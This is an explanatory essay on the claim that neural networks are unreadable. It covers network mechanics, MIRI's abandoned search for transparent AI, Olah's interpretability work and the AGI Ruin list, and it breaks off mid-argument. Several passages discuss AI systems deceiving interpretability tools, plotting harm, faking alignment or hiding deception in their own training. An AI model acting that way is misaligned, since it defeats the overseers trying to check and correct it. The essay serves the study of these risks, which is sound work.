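# "Giant inscrutable matrices": the claim that neural networks cannot be read and are therefore a bad basis for safe AI

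## What the weights of a network are and what "unreadable" can mean

Some critics of AI development call today's AI systems "giant inscrutable matrices", and this inscrutability is one of their main reasons for expecting disaster. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and a modern language model is stored as a set of such grids with billions or trillions of entries. The critics say that nobody can read these entries, so nobody can check what the system will do.

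Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI, and made the same complaint in a 2023 op-ed in TIME. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long written about what follows if machines become more intelligent than people. His MIRI paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* analyses I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still.

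To judge the complaint one has to know what the numbers do, and what it would take to have "read" them.

### What a network computes

A neural network is built from units, small calculations that each take in several numbers and put out one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, describes the calculation in two steps. The unit first multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Perhaps the most common is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

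Units are arranged in layers. The weights leading into a layer form a matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. The layer multiplies its inputs by this matrix, adds the biases and applies the non-linear function. The next layer takes the results as its inputs and does the same with its own matrix. Without the non-linear function, many layers could compute no more than one layer could, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Large language models have some extra components, but the individual operations are about this simple.

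A network's weights (people usually count the biases among them) stay fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers its units output while processing a particular input, and the network computes them again each time it runs. A downloaded model file therefore contains the weights but not the activations.

### A network small enough to read

The function XOR takes two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit with a yes-or-no output can compute it. Suppose a unit has weights v and w and bias c, and outputs 1 when vx + wy + c is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so c is at most zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so v + c and w + c are both above zero, and so is their sum, v + w + 2c. Since c is at most zero, v + w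 + c is at least as large as that sum, so it is also above zero. The unit therefore outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), where it should output 0.

Two ReLU units and a weighted sum are enough. Jurafsky and Martin take this network from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville:

- a = max(0, x + y)
- b = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = a − 2b

The unit a counts how many inputs are 1. The unit b is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 2b from a therefore gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and leaves 1 when only one is. This explanation is a complete reading of the network.

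### How training sets the numbers

Someone who knew the answer in advance chose those weights by hand. For tasks like translating or predicting text, nobody knows which weights would work. *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multi-layer networks, notes that in 1969 people could build a network for XOR but had no broadly effective way to find such weights automatically. Gradient descent now does this by changing all the weights in small steps that reduce a measured error.

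One step on the small network shows how. Suppose the output weights were 1 and −1.5 instead of 1 and −2. On the input (1, 1), a is 2 and b is 1, so the output is 0.5 when it should be 0, and the squared error is 0.25. By calculus, the rate at which this error changes is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the weight on a and 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the weight on b. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight a small multiple of its rate. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.9 and −1.55, and the output on (1, 1) falls to 0.25. The outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0) get slightly worse, falling from 1 to 0.9, but the total squared error over the four inputs drops from 0.25 to 0.0825. Further small steps, each taking account of all four inputs, bring the two weights to 1 and −2.

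In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much the error changes with each weight, starting at the output and working backwards. Minneker's *Neural Networks* (2026) dates it to 1986, nearly three decades after Rosenblatt's perceptron, a one-layer network that also adjusted its weights according to its mistakes. Training a language model uses the same procedure on a much larger scale. The weights begin as random numbers, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and training repeats the adjustments over an enormous amount of text.

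Engineers choose the network's layout, the data, the error measure and the size of the steps, but not the individual weights. If someone asks why a certain weight is 0.0132 rather than 0.0131, the only ready answer is that training ended at that value. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

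### The same behaviour from different numbers

Even in the small network, the tidy weights owe something to the textbook writers' taste. Multiply everything going into the unit a by 0.37, and everything going into b by 1.9. Then undo the change on the way out, dividing a's output weight by 0.37 and b's by 1.9:

- A = max(0, 0.37x + 0.37y)
- B = max(0, 1.9x + 1.9y − 1.9)
- output = 2.703A − 1.053B

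The last two weights are 1/0.37 and 2/1.9, rounded here to three decimals. With the unrounded values, the two networks agree on every input:

| x | y | a | b | a − 2b | A | B | Rescaled output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 0 |

The trick works because ReLU preserves positive factors, so max(0, 0.37z) is 0.37 times max(0, z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the rule for networks of any depth: each hidden unit can have its own positive factor, and the function stays exactly the same, though rounding on a real computer may change the last digits. The order of the units doesn't matter either. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026)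 shows that reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the sum they feed into unchanged, and that this holds for any non-linear function, not just ReLU. The number of possible orderings for a layer of 1,000 units has 2,568 digits.

All these versions have the same error on the training examples, so reducing that error does not favor the tidy one. The version gradient descent reaches depends on the random numbers it starts with.

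This arbitrariness can mislead someone who judges a unit's importance by its variance, meaning how widely its activation spreads around its average. Over the four inputs, the variance of a is 0.5 and that of b is about 0.19, so a looks more important. After rescaling, the variance of A is about 0.07 and that of B is about 0.68, which reverses the ranking although the network still computes the same function. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling units independently can put such a ranking into any order. It proposes multiplying each unit's variance by the square of its outgoing weight, which removes the effect of rescaling and gives 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b both before and after.

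### The size of a real model

The small network has nine weights, counting its biases. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Mo and Wu (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*, reported that no other model with public weights had as many. A person who read one weight per second without stopping would need almost 89,000 years to read them all.

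Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's model. According to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, they take up about 1.4 terabytes in a compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, and the model uses only 104 billion of them at a time, under 4 per cent. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists a version of 2.22 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Two bytes is the size of a number in "brain float", a 16-bit floating-point format that Google's Brain team designed in 2017. Berry (2026) explains in *Brain Numbers* that developers now do most large-scale training in this format. A floating-point format stores a number roughly as scientists write it, as a few digits and an exponent.

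### Having every number and understanding the system

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. The word is older than this use of it, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that people used it to mean different things. Some wanted a model simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation by hand. Others wanted every part to have an intuitive meaning, or wanted guarantees about the training algorithm. The XOR network passes the tests of simplicity and meaningful parts, while a model with trillions of weights fails the test of simplicity. Lipton added that humans have none of these kinds of transparency.

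Much recent work is called mechanistic interpretability and aims to recover the algorithm that a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues say we understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

By that standard, having the weights is only a start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network remains hard to understand even though a researcher knows every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, can repeat the experiment perfectly and can change any number in the middle of the calculation. A biologist studying a brain has nothing like this access. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels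 at which one can describe an information-processing machine: its physical implementation, the algorithm it follows and the goal of the computation.

In the small network, the three levels are easy to tell apart. The implementation is the nine numbers, the algorithm is "count the ones, then cancel a count of two", and the goal is "exactly one of the two". The tidy and rescaled networks have different implementations but the same algorithm and goal. For a large model, researchers have the full implementation but must discover the algorithm and the goal.

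Running a model and watching what it does is a poor substitute for understanding it. Four tests cover the XOR network completely because it has only four possible inputs. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible inputs of ten tokens. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so predicting the model's behavior on the rest requires some account of why it behaves as it does.

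The obvious approach is to go through the units and write down what each stands for, as with a and b above. This fails in large networks because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, single units respond to several kinds of thing. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more recognisable properties than it has units.

### Six claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the matrices inscrutable may mean any of six things.

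| Name | What it asserts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-number claim | A human who looks at the weights directly learns nothing from them. | Someone scrolling through Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes could not tell whether the model knows French. |
| Current-tools claim | Today's methods cannot establish whether a model is planning harm. | An auditor with all the weights and the best available software cannot tell a helpful model from one that is biding its time. |
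| In-time claim | Adequate methods will not arrive before dangerous systems do. | The methods need twenty more years of work, and the dangerous systems need five. |
| In-principle claim | No method could ever make large trained networks understandable enough. | After centuries of research, people still have no account of a large network that is both correct and short enough to follow. |
| Comparative claim | Some other way of building AI would give systems that are easier to read. | Engineers build a program as capable as K3 out of parts whose purposes they know, and can trace its decisions. |
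| Insufficiency claim | Reading a model correctly would still not tell anyone how to build a safe one. | Researchers find a plan to deceive them inside a model, and do not know how to train a model without one. |

Three of these can be ordered from strongest to weakest. If no method could ever be adequate, none will arrive in time, and if none will arrive in time, the present ones are not adequate. The reverse does not follow, since today's tools might be too weak and next year's strong enough, or a problem might be solvable in a century but not in a decade.

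The raw-number claim is the most basic one and supports very little by itself. It can be true while the in-principle claim is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold roughly that combination of views. They think that features, the variables that matter in a model's computation, are generally not individual weights or units, and that researchers have to discover them much as physicists discovered subatomic particles. But they also propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training examples. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true. The conjecture is an assumption of the research programme, and the in-principle claim is close to its negation.

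The insufficiency claim is separate from all the claims about reading. Someone could accept that researchers will soon read every model perfectly and still hold the insufficiency claim, much as a doctor may have an excellent scan of a tumour but no way to treat it.

The claim that neural networks are harder to read than other kinds of AI should be tested on systems with the same abilities. Lipton observed that rule lists and decision trees, which many people consider transparent, can grow so large that a compact neural network would be clearer.

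Someone can also accept the in-time claim while rejecting the comparative one. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay against the phrase, agrees that the raw numbers are unintelligible but argues that an easier-to-read alternative probably does not exist. It adds that this could be very bad news for anyone who is pessimistic about interpretability and expects powerful AI soon, because the lack of an alternative does not make the matrices easier to interpret.

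## 2016 to 2021: MIRI's search for a more transparent kind of AI

MIRI was pessimistic about opaque AI systems years before Yudkowsky called them giant inscrutable matrices. Its researchers first studied how to ensure the safety of systems trained by ordinary methods. From 2017 they also looked for an alternative to gradient descent. They published almost nothing about this work, and in 2020 they gave up on it as their main effort.

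### The 2016 machine-learning agenda

In its early years as a research group, MIRI mostly worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoners and made no assumption about whether real AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. In May 2016 MIRI announced, in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*, that three researchers, half its team, would spend most of at least the next year on the narrower question of what to do if techniques like those already in use led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that reasons about as well as people across all domains. Progress in deep learning had persuaded them that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful.

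They listed eight technical problems, and one of them, "informed oversight", dealt directly with transparency. For example, a person training a system to write original stories needs to know whether a story is plagiarised, but may not be able to tell by reading it. The system should therefore produce a report with each story, containing the information the person needs to judge it. Later that year, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the full agenda, described this as a way of designing more transparent systems, ones that help their operators understand why the systems chose an action.

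This differs from reading weights because the system gives an account of itself, and that account is only as good as the training that produced it. The May announcement warns about a related problem that seems to apply here too. When a system learns to imitate people by fooling a judge, the training rewards it only for copying what the judge can detect.

MIRI continued its older theoretical work with the other half of its time. It argued that a formal theory of reliable reasoning might give very strong guarantees about advanced AI, at a time when the most successful machine-learning techniques were often poorly understood. It expected alignment to be much harder without such a theory.

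### Can anyone align "messy" AI?

The 2016 agenda assumed that it was at least worth trying to align a system produced by ordinary training. MIRI's senior researchers doubted this and argued about it for years with Paul Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach, moved towards machine learning and later worked at OpenAI. They called AI "messy" if a search process such as gradient descent had found it and nobody understood the result, and "principled" if it followed a theory that its designers understood.

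Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, preferred the principled kind. Minimax, a classic method for playing games like chess, shows the appeal. The program looks at each of its possible moves, assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A person could follow the same steps, and so can explain satisfactorily why the program moved its rook. Training a network on the same game may produce a stronger player without such an explanation. Likewise, training a network to guess which mathematical statements are true does little to clarify how one should reason about unproved mathematics, because whatever solution the network found is somewhere in its weights. Soares agreed that intuitions like these were among the main ones behind his work.

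Christiano didn't expect safety researchers to come up with more powerful methods than everyone else, because they are a small part of the field. He wanted to take whatever technique worked, including deep learning, and modify it to make it pursue what people want while keeping most of its power. If that turned out to be impossible for some technique, he hoped to find out exactly why, since a clear obstruction would help persuade people to treat the technique with care. He did not know how much more an aligned system would cost to run, and found both an extra 0.1 per cent and an extra 1,000 per cent plausible.

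Soares also worried about this disadvantage. But he hoped that a careful project would get far enough ahead, perhaps because its algorithms were more principled, that it would not have to compete with other projects for long.

Yudkowsky thought opacity was only one of the problems with trained systems. In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, he compared gradient descent with natural selection. Natural selection optimised humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up with hundreds of goals, none of which is to spread as many copies of their genes as possible. He expected any general intelligence built with methods like the current ones to diverge from its training objective in the same way. Christiano thought the comparison showed that the problem existed but showed little about how hard it was, since evolution made no attempt to prevent it. Human trainers could deliberately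 set up situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different behaviour. They could use a system nearly as clever as the new one to supervise it. They could also try simple ways of finding out what the system was thinking, and use what they learned to devise harder tests. He compared the task to breeding an animal for docility, and thought there was a reasonable chance that fairly basic methods would work.

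That last suggestion needs some ability to look inside, though a much weaker one than a complete reading of the weights.

The two sides were closer than their labels suggest. By one account from around 2018, Soares expected that an aligned AGI, if anyone managed to build one, would most likely combine ordinary machine learning for narrow jobs with parts that look nothing like contemporary machine learning. He and Christiano differed over how far the tools of 2018 fell short, though they never fully specified the difference. The research group AI Impacts interviewed Christiano and, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, described his remaining disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

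Outsiders had a more basic worry, that MIRI's theory would never apply to real systems. Daniel Dewey ran the technical AI safety work of the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI, and about 10 per cent once he allowed for other research that might make it unnecessary. He knew of no complete set of axioms for reasoning that had helped anyone design or repair a working AI system. He also thought it fairly likely that early advanced systems would not be understandable in MIRI's terms at all.

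Soares replied with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, a small decision that was still causing security holes decades later. He thought that early confusions about reasoning could cause similarly long-lasting problems. He also predicted that a serious flaw in an AGI design would most likely mean that the system simply didn't work.

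One commenter on Dewey's post made what may be the best transparency argument for MIRI's approach. The commenter argued that good theory might draw the whole field away from opaque designs, whereas someone following Christiano would always have to compete with rivals willing to use any opaque technique that worked. Another commenter replied that such a shift was possible but very unlikely, and that MIRI had not given good arguments for expecting it.

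### The 2018 research directions

By then MIRI was already working on an alternative, through a research programme it had begun in 2017. Soares's *2018 Update*, published in November 2018, explained the programme's aims. The first was to find new low-level foundations for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to use instead of those of gradient descent. Optimization here means searching for whatever scores well on some measure. Gradient descent is a very general way to do this, since much the same procedure can train a network to translate or to play Go.

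Soares wanted a broadly applicable approach for some of the same reasons, with results that people could understand and direct. He did not promise that it would need less computing power than machine learning, be faster to develop or be easier to use. He wrote that the algorithms MIRI was studying would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

He compared the kind of gain he had in mind to interval arithmetic. Computers round their results, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic deals with this by carrying a lower and an upper bound through the calculation. For the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives the bounds 1.974 and 2.025, and the true root lies between them. It is no faster than ordinary arithmetic, and its only advantage is that the user knows how large the error can be. MIRI's work could succeed by doing something similar for optimization,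 making it possible to align AI without changing the available ways of building it.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. It planned to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any yet put into a computer environment. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and MIRI was recruiting engineers as well as mathematicians.

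The post also contains an early version of the complaint that this report follows. Soares wrote that even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". He thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe, especially if people developed it by brute force and with techniques that are hard to interpret. In the previous section's terms, his worry about opacity is close to the in-time claim, not the in-principle claim, and his hope for a better approach is the comparative claim. In a footnote, he allowed that the easiest path to an alignable AGI might run through the descendants of gradient descent and deep learning.

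Another MIRI researcher, speaking only for himself, was blunter in about 2019. He expected business-as-usual machine learning to produce "completely uninterpretable" systems, and did not believe that work on transparency could fix this. He thought the only hope was for people building such systems to understand much more clearly what they were doing.

The 2018 post is weak evidence for the comparative claim because it shows no example of the more transparent optimizer. Soares acknowledged this. He was excited about "deconfusion", which he described as being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense, and he conceded that for the moment people had to recognise it mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations.

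MIRI had also decided to keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. This was partly to save time, since Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from write-ups of half-formed ideas. He also feared that some results might make AI more powerful before anyone had made it safe. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, even though running an image classifier takes little probability theory. A good theory of optimization might likewise lead to more powerful AI, and it was hard to predict which insights would do so. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas for this reason, and reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty showing donors that the work was worth funding.

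### Chris Olah's opposite bet

While MIRI looked for a substitute for trained networks, Chris Olah was studying the networks themselves. He led the Clarity team at OpenAI and had previously worked at Google Brain. The fullest early account of how he thought this work could make AI safer is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger, who was a MIRI researcher by the following year, wrote it after long conversations with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation of them.

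Olah believed that very strong interpretability was possible, and thought this set him apart from many people in AI safety. He compared it to reverse compilation, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from the instructions a machine runs. The recovered code for a large network might be as long as the Linux operating-system kernel, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it. In his experience, networks seemed to learn meaningful features, and he thought that with enough effort researchers could work them all out, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. His team had found, for instance, that image networks often recognise a dog by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the two.

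Olah expected interpretability to help safety in several ways, and put auditing first. Developers could examine a network before releasing it and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. To measure progress, his team used an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

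Another benefit was better design. Olah compared machine learning researchers with bridge-builders who have only seen others pile up wood, and who may not realise what to worry about in a bigger bridge until somebody shows them a proper structural analysis. If it became normal for researchers to partly understand their models, the parts they did not understand would start to look alarming.

He wanted much of the field to become something like a natural science, with researchers cataloguing the circuits found in different networks. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already trace the pathways of things they did not build. He had founded a journal, Distill, partly so that people could make academic careers out of such work.

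Olah had two further uses in mind. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, although this might only teach it to look transparent. People could also train a model to predict the world, then examine its internals to see what it had learned, without ever letting it act. Hubinger reports that Olah called this "microscope AI" and agreed that it would probably lose out to systems that do act.

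Olah thought that very simple models are easy to read, that somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express clean concepts, and that still better ones become clearer again. As evidence, he pointed out that InceptionV1, a strong image network, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He guessed that the improvement would continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to us. Yudkowsky and Soares were worried mainly about systems beyond that point. Hubinger thought that AI help with interpretation might prevent this decline in readability, but neither he nor Olah could test this in 2019. Hubinger also said that the hopes for auditing depended on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools, and a system planning harm would have every reason to try to deceive them.

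For systems up to about human level, Olah's case in 2019 was a direct argument against the claim that neural networks cannot be read in principle. It was a weaker argument against the claim that they cannot be read in time. His evidence came from image networks, and his plan depended on how fast the work of reading a model grows with the model's size.

Like Soares, Olah accepted that understanding neural networks could speed up AI in general. If understanding a network was a better way to improve it than automated trial and error, AI would advance faster, but the field would also move towards deliberate design, which he expected to help alignment a good deal. If it wasn't, understanding would not speed up AI and would still be useful for auditing. He was willing to bet that the benefits were larger. He published his work, so other people could check it, whereas nobody outside MIRI could check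 the new optimizer.

### How the search ended

In 2018 Soares wrote that none of those involved expected the new research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI still felt that it was making steady progress on its new directions, though the concrete results had disappointed it. A year later Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that further work had made the senior staff more pessimistic. Soares was harsher in a statement reproduced in the LessWrong notice *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*. He wrote that the effort had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the directions back and looking for new approaches. The older theoretical work continued.

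MIRI never released the technical details, so it is hard to draw a general lesson from this. The researchers may have found that an optimizer can't be both general and easy to read. They may equally have had a sound idea that needed fifty people and twenty years, or a poor one that an outside critic could have refuted in a month. MIRI later explained that the work had progressed too slowly to offer significant hope, which leaves open whether a transparent alternative is possible. Three or four years of work by a small organisation is weak evidence about what the whole field could do.

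MIRI's search weakened the claim that neural networks are harder to read than the alternatives, because the people most motivated to find a more readable foundation for AI had nothing to show that a sceptic could examine. Olah's approach had at least produced findings that others could repeat, though these were still far from showing whether an AI was planning harm.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 mostly looking for more promising plans, while still giving the old ones some smaller-scale support. It later said that no research direction it knew of, its own or anyone else's, offered significant hope, though several offered a "tiny scrap".

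## 2022: what the AGI Ruin list says about reading networks

In June 2022, a year and a half after Soares judged that MIRI's search for a transparent alternative had largely failed, Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on the forum LessWrong. He gave 43 numbered reasons to expect that the first AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. Items 25 to 33 come under a heading about the difficulty of "sufficiently good and useful transparency / interpretability", and the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" appears in items 25 and 26.

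Two detailed replies came that summer. Paul Christiano, who had argued with MIRI about "messy" AI for years, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August, gave the personal views of eight anonymous members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on every item in the AGI Ruin list.

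The table sorts the nine items by the six claims from the first section. The last column counts the ratings that DeepMind team members attached to their written comments. Not all eight members commented on every item, so these counts are not the full vote.

| Item | What Yudkowsky asserts | Which claim | Ratings in the DeepMind comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nobody has any idea what goes on inside the matrices. | Current-tools | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
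| 26 | Knowing that one system is plotting does not give us a stronger one that isn't. | Insufficiency | 4 mostly agree |
| 27 | Training against a detector of bad thoughts also trains for bad thoughts that it misses. | Insufficiency, for one use of reading | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree, 1 not sure |
| 28 | People cannot foresee all the options that a smarter system considers. | None of the six | No comments |
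| 29 | People cannot tell from an AI's output whether the consequences will be good. | None of the six | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree |
| 30 | No output powerful enough to save the world is one that people can check. | None of the six | 2 disagree |
| 31 | A system that wants to deceive can fool anyone who only watches its behaviour. | None of the six | 3 agree, 1 unclear |
| 32 | Human words show too little of human thought to train a powerful system by imitation. | None of the six | 1 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
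| 33 | The contents would be alien even if we could see them. | Perhaps in-principle | 1 agree, 2 unclear, 1 disagree |

Across the full set of ratings, the team reported strong agreement on item 28 and the most division on items 30, 32 and 33.

The copy of the list on MIRI's website differs slightly from the 2022 version. Its numbering stops at 36, and its introduction cites the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. But the items on reading networks have hardly changed. The DeepMind team mostly copied its summaries from the list's bold type, and its versions of items 25 and 27 match sentences on the website word for word. Its version of item 26 is three words shorter than the website's.

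### Nothing "impossible in principle"

In the introduction on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that any of the difficulties would be impossible for human science to solve with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

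His example of such a simple idea is ReLU, the function in the small XOR network. For the first decades of the field, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope at every layer, so after ten layers the slopes alone shrink the training signal to less than a millionth of its size, and the early layers hardly learn. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it does not shrink the signal there. Yudkowsky expects people to build the first dangerous AI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will have found the equivalent of ReLU yet.

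In his view, this is fatal because of the "first critical try". The first time anyone runs a system that could kill everybody, its alignment has to work, since nobody would survive to correct a mistake. He also makes this point in item 3, and adds that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. So his denial that alignment is impossible does not rest only on the introduction, which was later revised.

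He also sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety, or for an AI that shares human values exactly. By this standard, researchers would need to understand a network only well enough to be reasonably sure that it won't kill everyone, so his complaint is not that they lack a complete account of every weight.

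Yudkowsky therefore did not make the in-principle claim in the list. Read together with the introduction, item 25 amounts to the in-time claim that nobody can tell whether a model is plotting, and that researchers are not on course to be able to tell by the time it matters. But he did not deny the in-principle claim either. His imagined textbook explains how to build an aligned superintelligence, and its advice might be to avoid giant trained networks altogether. Someone could believe that such a textbook is possible and still think that nobody will ever understand GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

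Some of Yudkowsky's readers did make impossibility claims. Hubinger, who had written up Olah's views in 2019, commented under the list that even arbitrarily good transparency tools could not verify a model's safety without access to its training process. For example, a deceptive model might have influenced its own training to hide its deception cryptographically. Yudkowsky encouraged him to write down more such claims, but said he had been trying to list more central difficulties.

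### What the tools of 2022 could answer

In item 25 Yudkowsky writes that graphs of a transformer's attention don't help with the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" A transformer is the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors. In each layer it computes, for every token, a set of percentages that determine how much information to take from each earlier token. This is called attention, and software can draw the percentages as lines between words. For the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", a thick line from "it" to "cat" would suggest that the model has connected the pronoun with the animal.

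Yudkowsky is right that attention graphs show which words a layer drew on but not what it did with them. For example, a model that attends strongly to the word "poison" could be writing a warning label or a recipe for poison.

Taken literally, "no idea" was too strong even in 2022, since Olah's team had already worked out how some image networks recognise dogs. One DeepMind respondent wrote that interpretability had made impressive progress, more than they had expected in 2017, but was still far from explaining most of what happens inside a network. Nobody who commented claimed that existing tools could answer Yudkowsky's question. The respondent who chose "unclear" agreed that researchers didn't have much idea at the time, and was mainly unsure whether they would understand more soon enough. Another mostly agreed but called the item misleading, because people could plausibly do better later.

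So they disagreed about whether researchers could learn to read networks in time, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was far too confident that they couldn't. He agreed that interpretability looked hard and that many people were unreasonably optimistic about it. But he thought Yudkowsky was mostly ignorant of the state of the field, and too pessimistic about how much researchers could come to understand and what they could do with that understanding. He would have had some sympathy with the same claims if Yudkowsky had made them with moderate confidence.

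Christiano also thought Yudkowsky kept moving from the claim that a particular method fails to the claim that no method will work in time. To support the second claim, one has to cover every method that future researchers might choose, including improved versions of the ones that fail today. Christiano argued that a pessimist should at least engage with the strongest existing proposals and ask whether people could overcome each objection as they learned more.

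This is a good objection to certainty, but it doesn't show that adequate tools were likely to arrive. Christiano warned that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument, and he cited no results on interpretability. A commenter on his post wrote that recent work suggested machine-learning systems might be much more interpretable than Yudkowsky seemed to think, but gave no details.

They also disagreed about how much people could learn before the first critical try. Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on that try, but denied that researchers would have to solve the problem without experiments. He said, for example, that researchers already had standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, and that they could work towards such standards by ordinary trial and error on systems that are not dangerous.

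In item 3, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubts that it carries over to stronger ones. In item 13, he guesses that around half the alignment problems of a superintelligence would first appear only after systems begin to change their behaviour in order to look aligned. This is a serious problem for reading tools in particular, because testing a detector only on models with nothing to hide shows little about whether it would catch a model that is hiding something. Christiano replied that researchers could study this kind of deception in advance and, if they solved it, could then study whatever it had been concealing. Olah's auditing game, in which one researcher plants a flaw for another to find, is a simple version of such a study.

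The list's most direct statement about inner workings is item 17. Yudkowsky writes there that, with current training methods, nobody has a general idea of how to put a particular inner property into a system or check that it is there, and that people can only train on and observe behaviour. This combines the insufficiency claim with the current-tools claim. It divided the DeepMind team more than item 25 did. One respondent agreed, two mostly agreed, and two mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability could solve the problem.

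### Finding a plot and building a model without one

Item 26 begins by granting that researchers can read a network. The argument is easier to judge with its steps written out, two of which Yudkowsky supplies in other items:

1. Researchers read a medium-strength system, still too weak to kill everyone, and find that it is planning to do so.
2. The developer refuses to run it. Less careful developers carry on, and about two years later one of them has a system that can destroy the world.
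3. Only a stronger AI that is safe could stop them.
4. Finding the plan in the medium-strength system does not give anyone a way to build a stronger system without such a plan.
5. Therefore the finding does not prevent the catastrophe.

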